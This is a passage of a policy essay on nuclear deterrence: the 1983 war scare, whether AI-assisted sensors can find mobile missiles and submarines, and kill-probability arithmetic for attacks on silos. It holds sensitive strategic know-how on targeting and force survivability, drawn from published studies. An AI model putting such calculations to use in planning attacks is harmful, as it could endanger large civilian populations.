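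By the end of the 1970s, the KGB was also using a computer model called VRYAN, in which the V stood for the Russian word for "surprise". The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB thought that a score of 60 would keep the country safe from a first strike and that 70 would give a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it reached 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Advisory Board repeats a report that a Soviet attack would then have followed within weeks, but it found no evidence that the Politburo, the ruling committee, had made any plans based on the model.

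The KGB's model measured relative power, so even with perfect data it could not have shown whether the United States meant to attack. Analysts had assumed from the start that a sufficiently superior America might strike, which meant that a stagnating Soviet economy could move the score closer to the danger line without any American preparations for war. Similar assumptions could distort the results of the AI systems that states now use to judge a rival's intentions.

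Soviet fears had some basis. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been far more than it needed to devastate the United States. Soviet planners could therefore see the result as a military disaster even though it would give an American leader a decisive reason not to attack.

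### How close did the 1983 war scare come to war?

While they waited for less vulnerable weapons, Soviet commanders prepared to fire the existing ones sooner. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be ready to launch within four hours; by the mid-1980s they could launch in 20 minutes. Bomber crews practised taking off on warning of an attack. New radars and satellites increased the expected warning of an attack by American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to 30. In late 1983, however, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet planners thought could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. They seem to have believed the missile's range was 2,500 kilometres, when it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow.

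The new satellites also created a danger of false alarms. On 26 September 1983, they registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and did not treat the alarm as an attack.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. This one used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to full alert. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to combat units. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert but did not recommend raising American readiness. In a 1989 memorandum he wrote that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use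 of nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns to release secret documents, republished the memorandum after the State Department quietly deleted it from an official history.

In 1984 American intelligence agencies told Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The Advisory Board later concluded that the agencies had understated the risk, and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". A historical study by the CIA (1997) also judged the Soviet fear closer to genuine than to a bluff.

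The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, draws on archives from former Soviet-bloc countries to reject the idea of a near miss. He argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Soviet bloc watched the exercise calmly. He quotes Andropov telling the head of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them.

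That was only two months after his warning to the KGB. He may have changed his mind, exaggerated to make his officers work harder, or believed that an attack was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. Miles argues persuasively that the Politburo was not about to order an attack, and the Advisory Board itself notes that American intelligence saw no large-scale Soviet mobilisation. But the military alert could still have been dangerous even if Soviet leaders were calm. Many of its steps were secret, so propaganda is an unlikely motive. The most plausible danger, which Perroots's inaction reduced, was that an American commander would answer the Soviet alert with one of his own, and that each side would then mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

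### Fast remedies and slow ones

The safest remedies took the longest. OTA expected no MX basing method to provide many survivable missiles much before 1990. The SS-25 and Perimeter both entered service in 1985, after the worst of the war scare. Shortening launch times and dispersing weapons took months or a few years, so frightened governments did that first, even though these steps left less time to catch a mistake.

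Better protection did not bring lasting confidence, because the other side kept looking for ways around it. American submarines followed the Deltas towards their bastions, and the United States began searching for the SS-25 in the year it was deployed. Long and Green think this challenges the idea that mutual vulnerability ends serious military competition. A leader who saw a rival spend heavily on finding his weapons might well wonder whether the rival thought a first strike could work.

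Others emphasise that deterrence held. *The Standstill Conundrum*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the certainty of retaliation was central to decades of stability and was the reason Britain and France could make do with small forces. Miles thinks leaders' shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean played a crucial part in preventing it.

Both views fit much of the evidence, since leaders can dread a war while their armed forces prepare to fight it. But secure retaliation cannot fully explain the peace. In 1961, when Soviet forces were still very vulnerable, President John F. Kennedy had officials draft a plan for a first strike but never used it. The United States probably had no better chance of disarming the Soviet Union for the rest of the Cold War.

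## Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

AI is making mobile missiles easier to find and may eventually do the same for submarines, but it helps with only part of the job. An attacker has to collect images and signals, recognise a weapon in them, check the sighting against other sensors, predict where the weapon is going and track it until a warhead arrives. AI can greatly speed up the recognising, checking and predicting. The images and signals still have to come from satellites, drones and microphones, which cannot see through a hillside or pick out a submarine that is much quieter than the sea around it.

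Suppose a launcher leaves a tunnel on a cloudy night. Ordinary cameras don't work in the dark and thick cloud blocks infrared ones too, so the attacker would probably rely on radar. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) describes two ways a radar satellite can search. It can combine the echoes it receives at different points along its orbit into one sharp picture, which works well for stationary objects. Or it can look for echoes whose frequency has shifted slightly because an object is moving towards or away from the satellite. This filters out stationary objects, so moving vehicles stand out.

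Software uses the launcher's speed and a road map to predict its next position. At a junction, the software follows a possible track down every road. If the launcher disappears, the software marks the spot as a possible hiding place. AI could improve these predictions, for instance by learning from past exercises which roads the crews prefer. It could also match radar tracks with intercepted radio messages much faster than analysts can. It can't do anything about the weather, but it could help decide where each satellite should look.

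### 99 launchers and 999 false alarms

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that AI lets the military "find the needle in the haystack". But mobile missiles and submarines are rare, which causes trouble even for very accurate software.

Suppose a country has 100,000 large trucks, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A classifier (software that sorts images into categories) correctly flags 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other trucks. It finds 99 launchers and misses one. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary trucks, so

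share of flagged vehicles that are launchers = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

An attacker that fired at every flagged vehicle would waste about nine weapons in ten. Checking each flagged vehicle with a second sensor of the same quality would help enormously, provided that the two sensors made their mistakes independently:

| Sensors that must agree | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
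|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Three | 97 | 0.1 | over 99% |

Each extra check removes nearly all the remaining false alarms but also misses another launcher. That trade-off would be excellent for ordinary targeting but may not be for a disarming strike, because three missed launchers could destroy three cities. The attacker could also accept vehicles flagged by only two of the three sensors, which would miss fewer launchers but mistake more trucks for launchers.

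Real sensors often make the same mistakes. A fuel tanker that looks like a launcher in one camera's images will probably look like one in another's, and no camera can see a launcher under a bridge. The best second check is therefore a different kind of evidence, such as a radio signal or an informer's report.

In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) writes that during the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and agents seldom reported. Today drones, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and insiders could each "touch" the same target repeatedly without its crew noticing. Bracken doesn't expect a breakthrough from any single sensor. He compares the hunt to Uber, which built its business by combining phones, digital maps and online payments that already existed. AI would direct the sensors, find targets in the data they collect and pass those targets to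 the weapons. He finds that the United States, China and Russia are sharply increasing their investment in such systems, though China mainly wants to track ships and aircraft.

Because launchers are rare, the software is also harder to train. In the example above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9 percent of the trucks but useless. Loss warned that algorithms might learn to do this because they would see few pictures of real launchers, and that artificial pictures might teach them to flag the wrong vehicles. He also doubted that software could work out a vehicle's purpose from its appearance. Those objections have weakened since 2019, because image-recognition models now need far fewer examples of a new object. His objection about testing still holds. An attacker can test its software on exercises and old images, but it can't find out how well the software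 works against an opponent's wartime tricks until it has started the war.

### Keeping a launcher in sight

Li, who worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied a planned American system of 21 radar satellites. Each could watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before another took over, so coverage could in principle be continuous. But the satellites would mostly look from the side, so buildings and hills could block their view. They also could not look straight down, because the ground directly below sends back too strong an echo.

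Li calculated that on a street with three-storey buildings, the radar would detect a launcher only while the satellite was between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon, which gave it less than a one-in-four chance of detection. The chance was slightly better on a road between hills that sloped at 45 degrees. It was almost zero on a road lined with leafy trees, because the radar wavelength he assumed does not penetrate foliage.

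More satellites would improve the first two figures. With several hundred in orbit, one would often be at a suitable angle, and a crew could no longer use orbit timetables to choose the sheltered side of the road. Pimpale judges that the United States and China could both have continuous radar coverage by 2030. Trees would still be a problem, because although a satellite might use a longer wavelength that gets through leaves, its pictures would usually be coarser.

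Moving-target radar also misses anything slower than about 2.4 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a launcher would move only 1.2 kilometres in half an hour. That would not be far enough to escape a 100-kiloton warhead aimed at its starting point, which Li estimates would destroy a typical launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. If the launcher drove unseen at 20 kilometres an hour, it could be 10 kilometres away in the same time, but driving fast in the open makes it easier for this kind of radar to detect.

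Even a small chance of losing each launcher makes it hard to track all of them when there are many. Suppose an attacker has found 100 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of tracking each one while the attacking missiles are in flight. If the chances are independent, the probability of tracking all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. At 95 percent for each launcher, the attacker would expect to lose five and would almost never track all 100.

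Li concluded that neither country could be confident. He thought the United States could probably destroy all 20 or so mobile missiles he expected China to have if it knew where they were, but he doubted that US radar could follow them if China took fairly simple precautions. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues more broadly that other scholars assume crews will operate their launchers badly, and so "vastly" underestimate how hard the launchers are to track.

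### Could sensors watch all of North Korea's roads?

The best-known estimate in favour of the attacker is Lieber and Press's 2017 calculation of how much of North Korea's road network American and allied sensors could see. According to Loss, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight radar drones, four inside North Korean airspace and four outside it, could watch about 97 percent of the roads constantly.

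Fifty evenly spaced passes would come about 29 minutes apart, leaving a launcher plenty of time to move. So the satellites could detect launchers but would struggle to track them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the drones, half of which would have to survive over hostile territory and keep up continuous coverage for as long as the crisis lasted.

The 97 percent is also a share of roads, not of launchers. North Korea probably keeps its launchers in underground tunnels until a crisis, so watching the roads would not reveal them before then. If its commanders could work out which 3 percent of the roads the drones could not see, they would use those. Loss's main objection is that the calculation assumes the Americans would recognise every launcher a sensor sees, when analysts would still have had to pick it out from everything else on the road. Inside Science, reporting on the study,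 also raised the volume of satellite data as a problem. AI has weakened both objections since 2017, but it has done less about the tunnels and the vulnerability of the drones.

Lieber and Press concede in the Belfer Center brief that finding hidden mobile forces remains a major challenge. They argue that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data links are making it easier, which is hard to dispute. But, as Ludvik's objection implies, searching China would be far harder than searching North Korea. China is about 80 times as large, so keeping the same density of drones would take more than 600, all within reach of some of the world's strongest air defences. An attacker could concentrate on the regions around known missile bases, but China could respond by sending its launchers further away.

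An attacker that achieved complete surprise might need to do much less tracking. Russia and China normally keep most of their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and Pimpale argues that tracking would matter mainly after they had raised their alert level and sent the launchers out. That gives a frightened government a strong reason to disperse early. But Bracken points out that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so would alarm everyone watching. A rival might read it as preparation for an attack, or decide to strike before the last launchers had left.

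### Iraq and Russia

The 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds, which produced no confirmed kills, illustrates the problem of false alarms. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. According to the official American survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, the crews had generally hit something, but most and perhaps all of the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors.

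By 2003 the United States had prepared much better. Fifteen agencies and commands mapped the areas, roads and hiding places that Iraqi launchers might use, and planned how aircraft and special forces would attack the launchers. No Scuds appeared, so nobody learned whether the preparations would have worked.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 looks at first like stronger evidence that attackers have the advantage. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an 18-month operation in which Ukraine's security service hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them close to the airfields. It reports 40 aircraft hit and cites an estimate that Ukraine damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That estimate assumes that many of Russia's bombers were already unfit to fly. The Nuclear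 Notebook reports seven Tu-95s destroyed, which is a safer minimum.

The bombers stood in the open at known bases, so finding them did not require AI. Any software that helped steer the drones did so after the bombers had been located. Ukraine was also not trying to disarm Russia, which could still have retaliated with missiles from silos, mobile launchers and submarines. The attack does show that cheap weapons smuggled close to their targets can reach aircraft thousands of kilometres behind a front line, and that a state can lose part of its nuclear force without warning.

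### Israel and the United States against Iran

Iran's launchers are a closer comparison because they move and hide. During its June 2025 campaign, Israel said it had destroyed 120 of them, about a third of Iran's force, so even by Israel's count about two-thirds survived. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, while later waves contained only tens. CSIS attributes the result to years of infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones, combined with precision strikes.

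The United States and Israel attacked Iran's missile force again in 2026, on a much larger scale. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled around 60 percent of an estimated 470 launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still*. In early April, after five weeks of daily strikes, American intelligence estimated that roughly half of the launchers were still intact, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israeli officials thought that only about 25 percent were still operational, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*.

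Buried launchers probably explain much of the disagreement. Israel's estimate of 25 percent excluded them, while the American count may have included launchers trapped under rubble, as The Jerusalem Post noted. If the two estimates otherwise agree, around 120 launchers were trapped but intact. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* relays a report from 11 April that Iran could repair many of its lost launchers or dig them out.

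For Israel, burying a launcher was almost as good as destroying it, because the launcher could not fire that week. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival could not treat a buried launcher as destroyed, because a crew that dug it out a month later could still destroy a city if it had a warhead and someone to order the launch.

Iran's missiles were hard even to count. In November 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Officials had low confidence in the estimate because the missiles were so hard to track. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) adds that Iran was rebuilding its stock despite the damage to its factories. An attacker that does not know how many missiles its enemy had at the start cannot know when it has destroyed them all.

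None of these estimates separates AI's contribution from that of drones, spies or air power. They suggest that all of these together accounted for at most roughly half the launchers in five weeks, or perhaps three-quarters if the buried ones count. A disarming first strike would need to destroy nearly all of them in under an hour.

Iran is an easier target than a nuclear rival. Its launchers gave away their positions whenever they fired, and the attackers could return day after day. In a nuclear war, the rival's first salvo might be the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on control of the air over China, which it would need to keep aircraft or drones waiting above a search area. Many U.S. conventional cruise missiles also lack the range to reach deep inland.

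Other differences point the opposite way. Israel and the United States used conventional weapons, which have to hit a launcher or the entrance to its tunnel. A nuclear warhead can miss by more than two kilometres and still destroy a launcher on the road, so an attacker willing to use hundreds of warheads could succeed with much less precise locations. The Iranian cases are the best evidence available on hunting launchers with modern sensors. They suggest that it can sharply reduce a state's missile fire without disarming it, but they cannot establish what a surprise nuclear attack would do.

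### Listening for submarines

A submerged submarine gives searchers less to detect than a mobile missile launcher, which can leave tracks on a road, send radio messages and appear in photographs. The submarine's main trace is faint sound, which the water distorts and which is harder to pick out as commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. American submarines use the open ocean, so the search area for them covers tens of millions of square miles.

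AI could help find submarines by learning what a stretch of sea normally sounds like and picking out a faint pattern across many microphones. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so software that could detect a signal half as strong would work about 40 percent further away, and each microphone would cover twice the area. A navy could cancel this gain by halving the sound its submarines make. Pimpale thinks AI could make submarines findable, but expects that better listening software alone would leave submarines with the advantage.

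A ship can also send out its own sound and listen for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. Low-frequency sonar of this kind has a range of perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres. To cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once, roughly the area of Canada, a navy would need about 320 to 1,270 ships, even if their search areas did not overlap. The sonar would also reveal each ship's position to every submarine in the area, including the other side's attack submarines.

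China's missile submarines would probably stay in a much smaller area near home. By the same arithmetic, covering 400,000 square kilometres, about the size of the Yellow Sea, would take only 13 to 51 ships. But echoes from the shallow seabed would shorten the ships' detection range, and the ships would be within reach of China's aircraft, missiles and submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Russia and China can also use AI and underwater sensors in these waters to detect boats hunting their submarines.

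### Wakes, magnets and lasers

Submarines give off other traces, but most are faint or short-range. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary detectors can pick this up from a few hundred metres away. In 2017 China developed a superconducting detector that could reportedly do so from 6 kilometres. Magnetic disturbances weaken with the cube of the distance, so doubling that range would need a detector eight times as sensitive. With a range of 6 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take around 88,000 detectors, so the technology looks much more useful for following a submarine than for finding one.

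Satellites could search far more widely. A moving submarine's reactor warms the water slightly, and its wake may reach the surface, where radar might detect it. Pimpale considers wakes and heat highly promising because detecting them depends mostly on modelling the ocean and processing signals, which AI research could speed up. The traces are strongest when a submarine is shallow or fast, so the method threatens Russian and Chinese submarines in coastal waters more than American ones, which can go deep and move slowly in the open ocean.

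Lasers on satellites might detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, and China is working on a system meant to reach 500. Cloud blocks the beam, so an attacker would have to wait for clear skies over every submarine at once. If ten submarines were at sea and each had an even chance of being under cloud, independently of the others, that would happen on about one day in 1,000. Neither lasers nor radar can penetrate sea ice, so Russian submarines can also hide beneath it.

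The most exotic idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything. Shielding cannot stop them, but they also pass through detectors, so one of the leading observatories uses 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. Pimpale is encouraged by a recent experiment in which a detector with only 3 kilograms of material picked up neutrinos from a reactor. But that detector was close to a power station, and the signal weakens with the square of the distance. Finding a submarine across an ocean would be so much harder that nobody should plan on this method.

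Underwater drones could avoid much of the search by waiting near a port and following a submarine when it leaves, as American submarines did in the Cold War. They would be cheaper than crewed submarines, and AI could let them work with little human control. Winter-Levy notes that most such drones cannot stay out for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. A drone that stays silent is of little use to an attacker, who needs to know where the submarine is at the time of the strike.

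### Will the oceans become transparent?

If any method makes the oceans "transparent", it will probably be a combination of these sensors. Pimpale forecasts that a state could achieve this within two to four years of AI being able to automate enough of the design and production work, which he does not expect until the mid-2030s. Parts of the forecast may prove too slow, since by late 2026 AI systems were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Pimpale says the greatest uncertainty is in manufacturing the sensors in large numbers, which relies heavily on factory workers' practical know-how.

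Tom Stefanick reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study that both Pimpale and 80,000 Hours discuss. He examined new ways to detect, attack and defend missile submarines, and judged that the submarines would probably remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years, because new technology would do more to help them hide than to help an enemy find them. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if both sides advance together, but his own argument depends on one side having a large lead in AI and using it faster than the other can respond.

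Stefanick's view is better supported for now. Every proposed sensor has a short range, a depth limit or trouble in some weather, and combining their data cannot reveal a submarine that none of them has detected. Even China's relatively noisy submarines seem hard to find reliably. In 2018 a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer said they were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them at the start of a crisis. But much of the evidence is secret, and a navy that learned to track a rival's submarines would have strong reasons to hide it.

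The danger is greatest for a state with few submarines at sea. If China had one submarine on patrol, an attacker would need to track only that one, perhaps by following it from port, whereas it would need to track eight or ten American submarines at the same time. Pimpale estimates that a new class of quieter submarines would take five to seven years to build, while new surveillance satellites might take one or two. In the meantime, a navy could send more submarines to sea and order them to go deeper and slower.

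## How many weapons would survive, and what do hardening and numbers add?

Unlike submarines, silos are in fixed places that an attacker already knows. Whether the missiles inside survive depends on how close each warhead lands, how much shock a silo can absorb and how many silos there are. Analysts have used the same short formula to estimate survival since the 1970s, but they still disagree about which values to put into it.

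### How close does a warhead have to land?

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the target. It grows with the power of the warhead and shrinks with the hardness of the silo, which analysts express as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Accuracy is usually given as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the shots fall. If the shots scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then

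kill probability = 1 − 0.5^(*r*²), where *r* = lethal radius ÷ CEP

If the lethal radius and the CEP are both 200 metres, *r* is 1 and the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance halves the CEP to 100 metres, *r* is 2 and the chance rises to 94 percent.

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, also gives a formula for the lethal radius. For a one-megaton warhead exploding on the ground, the two formulas together give these results:

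| Silo hardness | Lethal radius | Kill probability, CEP of 500 m | Kill probability, CEP of 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 psi | 723 m | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 psi | 369 m | 31% | over 99.9% |

Making the silo nearly seven times as hard only halves the lethal radius. This still helps a lot against a missile that usually misses by half a kilometre, but the extra concrete makes almost no difference against one with a CEP of 100 metres. Leitenberg's *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985) used the same two hardness levels to show how the Soviet Union could make its silos safe from a moderately accurate American missile.

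For very hard silos, the lethal radius shrinks with the cube root of hardness, so offsetting a halved CEP would require a silo eight times as hard, which nobody knows how to build. Snyder explains that the missile is more vulnerable than the concrete, because the blast jolts the ground and the silo moves with it, driving the wall into the missile. Engineers leave a gap around the missile and hang it on shock absorbers, but larger shock absorbers take up some of the gap. The American MX missile came in a protective canister that also narrowed the gap. Engineers improved the suspension to compensate, and the MX ended up no better protected than the older Minuteman. Snyder puts American silos at up to 2,000 psi and Russian ones at 900 to 1,500, and sees little reason to think that Chinese silos are harder than Russian ones.

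### An attack on 300 silos

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 300 silos. The lethal radius is 200 metres, the CEP is 100 metres, and nine missiles in ten work properly. A warhead from a working missile has about a 94 percent chance of destroying its silo, so each shot has a 0.9 × 0.94 ≈ 84 percent chance overall. If the shots succeed or fail independently, each silo has about a 2.4 percent chance of surviving both, and about seven of the 300 survive on average. The chance that none survives is about 0.06 percent.

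Real errors may not be independent. If the attacker has the wrong coordinates for a silo, both warheads will probably miss it. A software fault could stop every missile of the same type. The table compares these cases, keeping each shot's average chance of success at 84 percent:

| How errors arise | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| Every shot is independent | 7 | 0.06% |
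| Both shots at a silo always succeed or fail together | 47 | practically zero |
| There is a 10% chance that one fault stops every missile; otherwise all of them work | 31 | 28% |

If the missiles can fail only all at once, from a shared fault, the attacker is far more likely to destroy every silo than if they fail independently, but there is also a one-in-ten chance that all 300 silos survive. Testing missiles singly might never reveal a fault that appears only in a mass launch. Snyder's calculations assume no shared bias in aim. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates greatly exaggerated what a Soviet strike would destroy, partly because nobody knew how missiles would perform when hundreds flew at once.

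### Lieber and Press's 200 silos

Lieber and Press (2017) applied the standard formulas to 200 silos, roughly the number Russia then had. They assumed a hardness of 3,000 psi, which is more than Snyder credits to any country, and at first assumed that 80 percent of missiles would work. Between 1985 and 2017 better guidance reduced the Minuteman's CEP from 183 to 120 metres. The first and last results below are theirs, and the others follow from their kill probabilities:

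| Attack | Kill probability per warhead | Silos left on average |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III in 1985, two warheads per silo | 54% | 42 |
| Minuteman III in 2017, two per silo | 74% | 14 |
| Trident II submarine missile in 2017, two per silo | 80% | 8 |
| Trident II if 90% of missiles work, two per silo | about 90% | 2 |
| Trident II if 90% of missiles work, three per silo | about 90% | none |

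Firing a third warhead at a silo used to be nearly pointless. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or one explosion may destroy the next warhead. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a cloud of debris forms that can wreck anything flying into it, and the particles take about 20 minutes to settle. A warhead that missed could therefore shield the silo from later ones. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads miss so rarely that this problem has almost disappeared. Missiles can still break down, but one that fails far from the target raises no dust to block later warheads.

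They add that if a missile fails soon after launch, crews can now reassign its target to a spare within minutes. In their model, this lets an attack with two warheads per silo destroy all 200 silos. They also describe a new fuze that detects when a warhead will land short or long and changes the height of the explosion to bring it closer to the silo. The fuze roughly tripled the number of American submarine warheads that could threaten silos.

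"None" in the last row is an average of 0.2 rounded down, so there is still about an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survives. The attack would also use 600 warheads, most of what American submarines normally have at sea. Lieber and Press say their model leaves out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches on warning. The model still shows that hardening alone no longer protects a silo from the best American warheads. AI has contributed little to this change, because the warheads became more accurate through better navigation and ordinary computers.

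Accuracy might also make a strike less deadly to civilians. Lieber and Press modelled attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding on the ground would kill millions of people across the peninsula through fallout. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would kill about as many people as conventional attacks, provided the sites were outside cities. But such small bombs need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, and aircraft would have to carry them. Pimpale suggests that improved guidance could let missiles use very small warheads too, which would make a first strike easier for a leader to consider.

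### Conventional missiles

Snyder calculates that even non-nuclear cruise missiles can destroy silos. A Tomahawk, which American ships and submarines carry, could burrow into the ground beside a 1,500-psi silo and shake the missile inside to pieces. With a CEP of 3 metres, it would have a 99.8 percent chance of success. The smaller, air-launched JASSM would have a 92 percent chance. On Snyder's most pessimistic assumptions, including a CEP of 4 metres, these chances drop to 80 and 59 percent.

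Lieber and Press argued in 2016 that conventional weapons must hit a hardened target directly, and that jamming or bad weather could easily spoil their aim. If Snyder is right, a near miss is enough, but the Tomahawk's lethal radius is only about 9 metres. If jamming increased its CEP to 30 metres, its chance of destroying the target would fall to about 6 percent. It would also take nearly two hours to fly its full range of 1,600 kilometres, although Snyder notes that the victim might not detect it. Conventional missiles look more useful for destroying silos gradually during a war than for a disarming first strike.

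### How many survivors are enough?

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020), a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, modelled whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet attack in 1984 or an American attack in 2000 or 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". Wu therefore agrees with Lieber and Press that an attacker could destroy much of a modest arsenal. But Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence weakens as arsenals become more vulnerable, while Wu concludes that China needed very little to feel that it could deter an attack.

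Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China relied on what he calls "first strike uncertainty", which meant keeping its rivals from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. On his account, Chinese leaders asked whether an enemy could be sure that no missiles would survive, whereas a Western planner might ask how many were sure to survive. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, which announces a talk by Wu, adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival and trusted in the taboo against nuclear use.

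The danger is that this uncertainty can shrink quickly. In 2016 China had about 20 silos with missiles that could reach American cities. If an attacker fired two warheads at each, the kill probabilities above give these chances that at least one silo would survive:

| Kill probability per warhead | Chance that at least one of 20 silos survives |
|---|---|
| 54% | over 99% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 18% |

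China's mobile missiles would add to these chances. But a state that was content to leave an attacker uncertain in 1985 would need more weapons, or better hidden ones, to create the same uncertainty today. Lieber and Press argue that this holds for any standard of deterrence, and it is their best answer to Wu.

Wu also accepts that a little doubt may not be enough to deter an attacker. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack, even though it could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon. According to Wu, China's rivals began to believe in its ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the intermediate-range DF-3 missile, and China's own leaders did not feel confident in it until the mid-1980s.

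American officials once set a much higher standard. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that deterrence should rest on a threat to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia (NIPP 2023). Leitenberg describes a later dispute over whether even a large surviving force would deter. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force, and that the president would then hold back because the remaining Soviet warheads could destroy American cities. The physicist Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, were among those who replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint.

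Garwin and Bundy had the better of this argument, because Nitze's scenario required a Soviet leader to risk Soviet cities on a guess about how an American president would behave after a nuclear attack. History also suggests that a few dozen weapons can deter. By Henry Kissinger's estimate, which Leitenberg quotes, the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and the United States had about 2,000, yet the United States did not strike. However, as Ludvik argues, stronger states also had other reasons not to attack weaker ones, so this record cannot prove that a few surviving weapons will always be enough.

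A state may also need more surviving weapons in a crisis than in peacetime. By Ellsberg's reasoning about critical risk, a leader convinced that an enemy is about to launch 20 missiles might strike first and accept retaliation by two. Wu's low standard therefore seems reasonable in peacetime but much riskier during a war that one side is losing.

### Depth, spacing and empty silos

Deep burial still protects command posts and stored weapons very well. Better guidance can land a warhead exactly on top of a silo, but the rock above a deep bunker would still shield it. In calculations that Snyder cites, cratering and direct shock from a one-megaton surface explosion in hard rock almost completely disappear about 300 metres away, so a command post 700 metres down would be well out of range.

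A hardened command post can direct retaliation only if its orders get out, and its antennas and cables are easier to destroy than its rooms. Tunnels that hide mobile launchers have a similar weakness at their entrances. Lieber and Press estimate that two 1985 Minuteman warheads per site would have left eight of 100 moderately hard mobile-missile shelters standing, and that the best modern attacks would leave none. Several exits far apart would help. Digging equipment would too, because retaliation does not have to happen within the hour. Lieber and Press note that digging is so hard to hide that Chinese planners assume the United States has already found their underground sites.

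Spacing silos apart prevents one warhead from destroying two. If a warhead can destroy any silo within 369 metres, silos need to be at least 740 metres apart, or a warhead landing midway could destroy both. This takes more land, cable and guards, but it threatens nobody. Reagan's 1982 plan instead packed superhard silos together, in the hope that the first explosions would destroy the warheads that followed.

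Empty silos are a cheaper way to use up an attacker's warheads. The Atlantic Council (2021) describes American plans to spread 400 new missiles among 450 existing silos. If an attacker could not tell which 50 were empty, it would need 100 extra warheads to fire two at every silo. But a cautious rival may assume that every silo is full and build more missiles in response, so empty silos can contribute to an arms race almost as much as loaded ones.

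Silos of any kind also endanger people downwind. Philippe and Stepanov studied hypothetical American attacks on China's three new silo fields, with one or two warheads per silo, and found that fallout could deliver lethal doses of radiation hundreds of kilometres away.

### More silos or more warheads?

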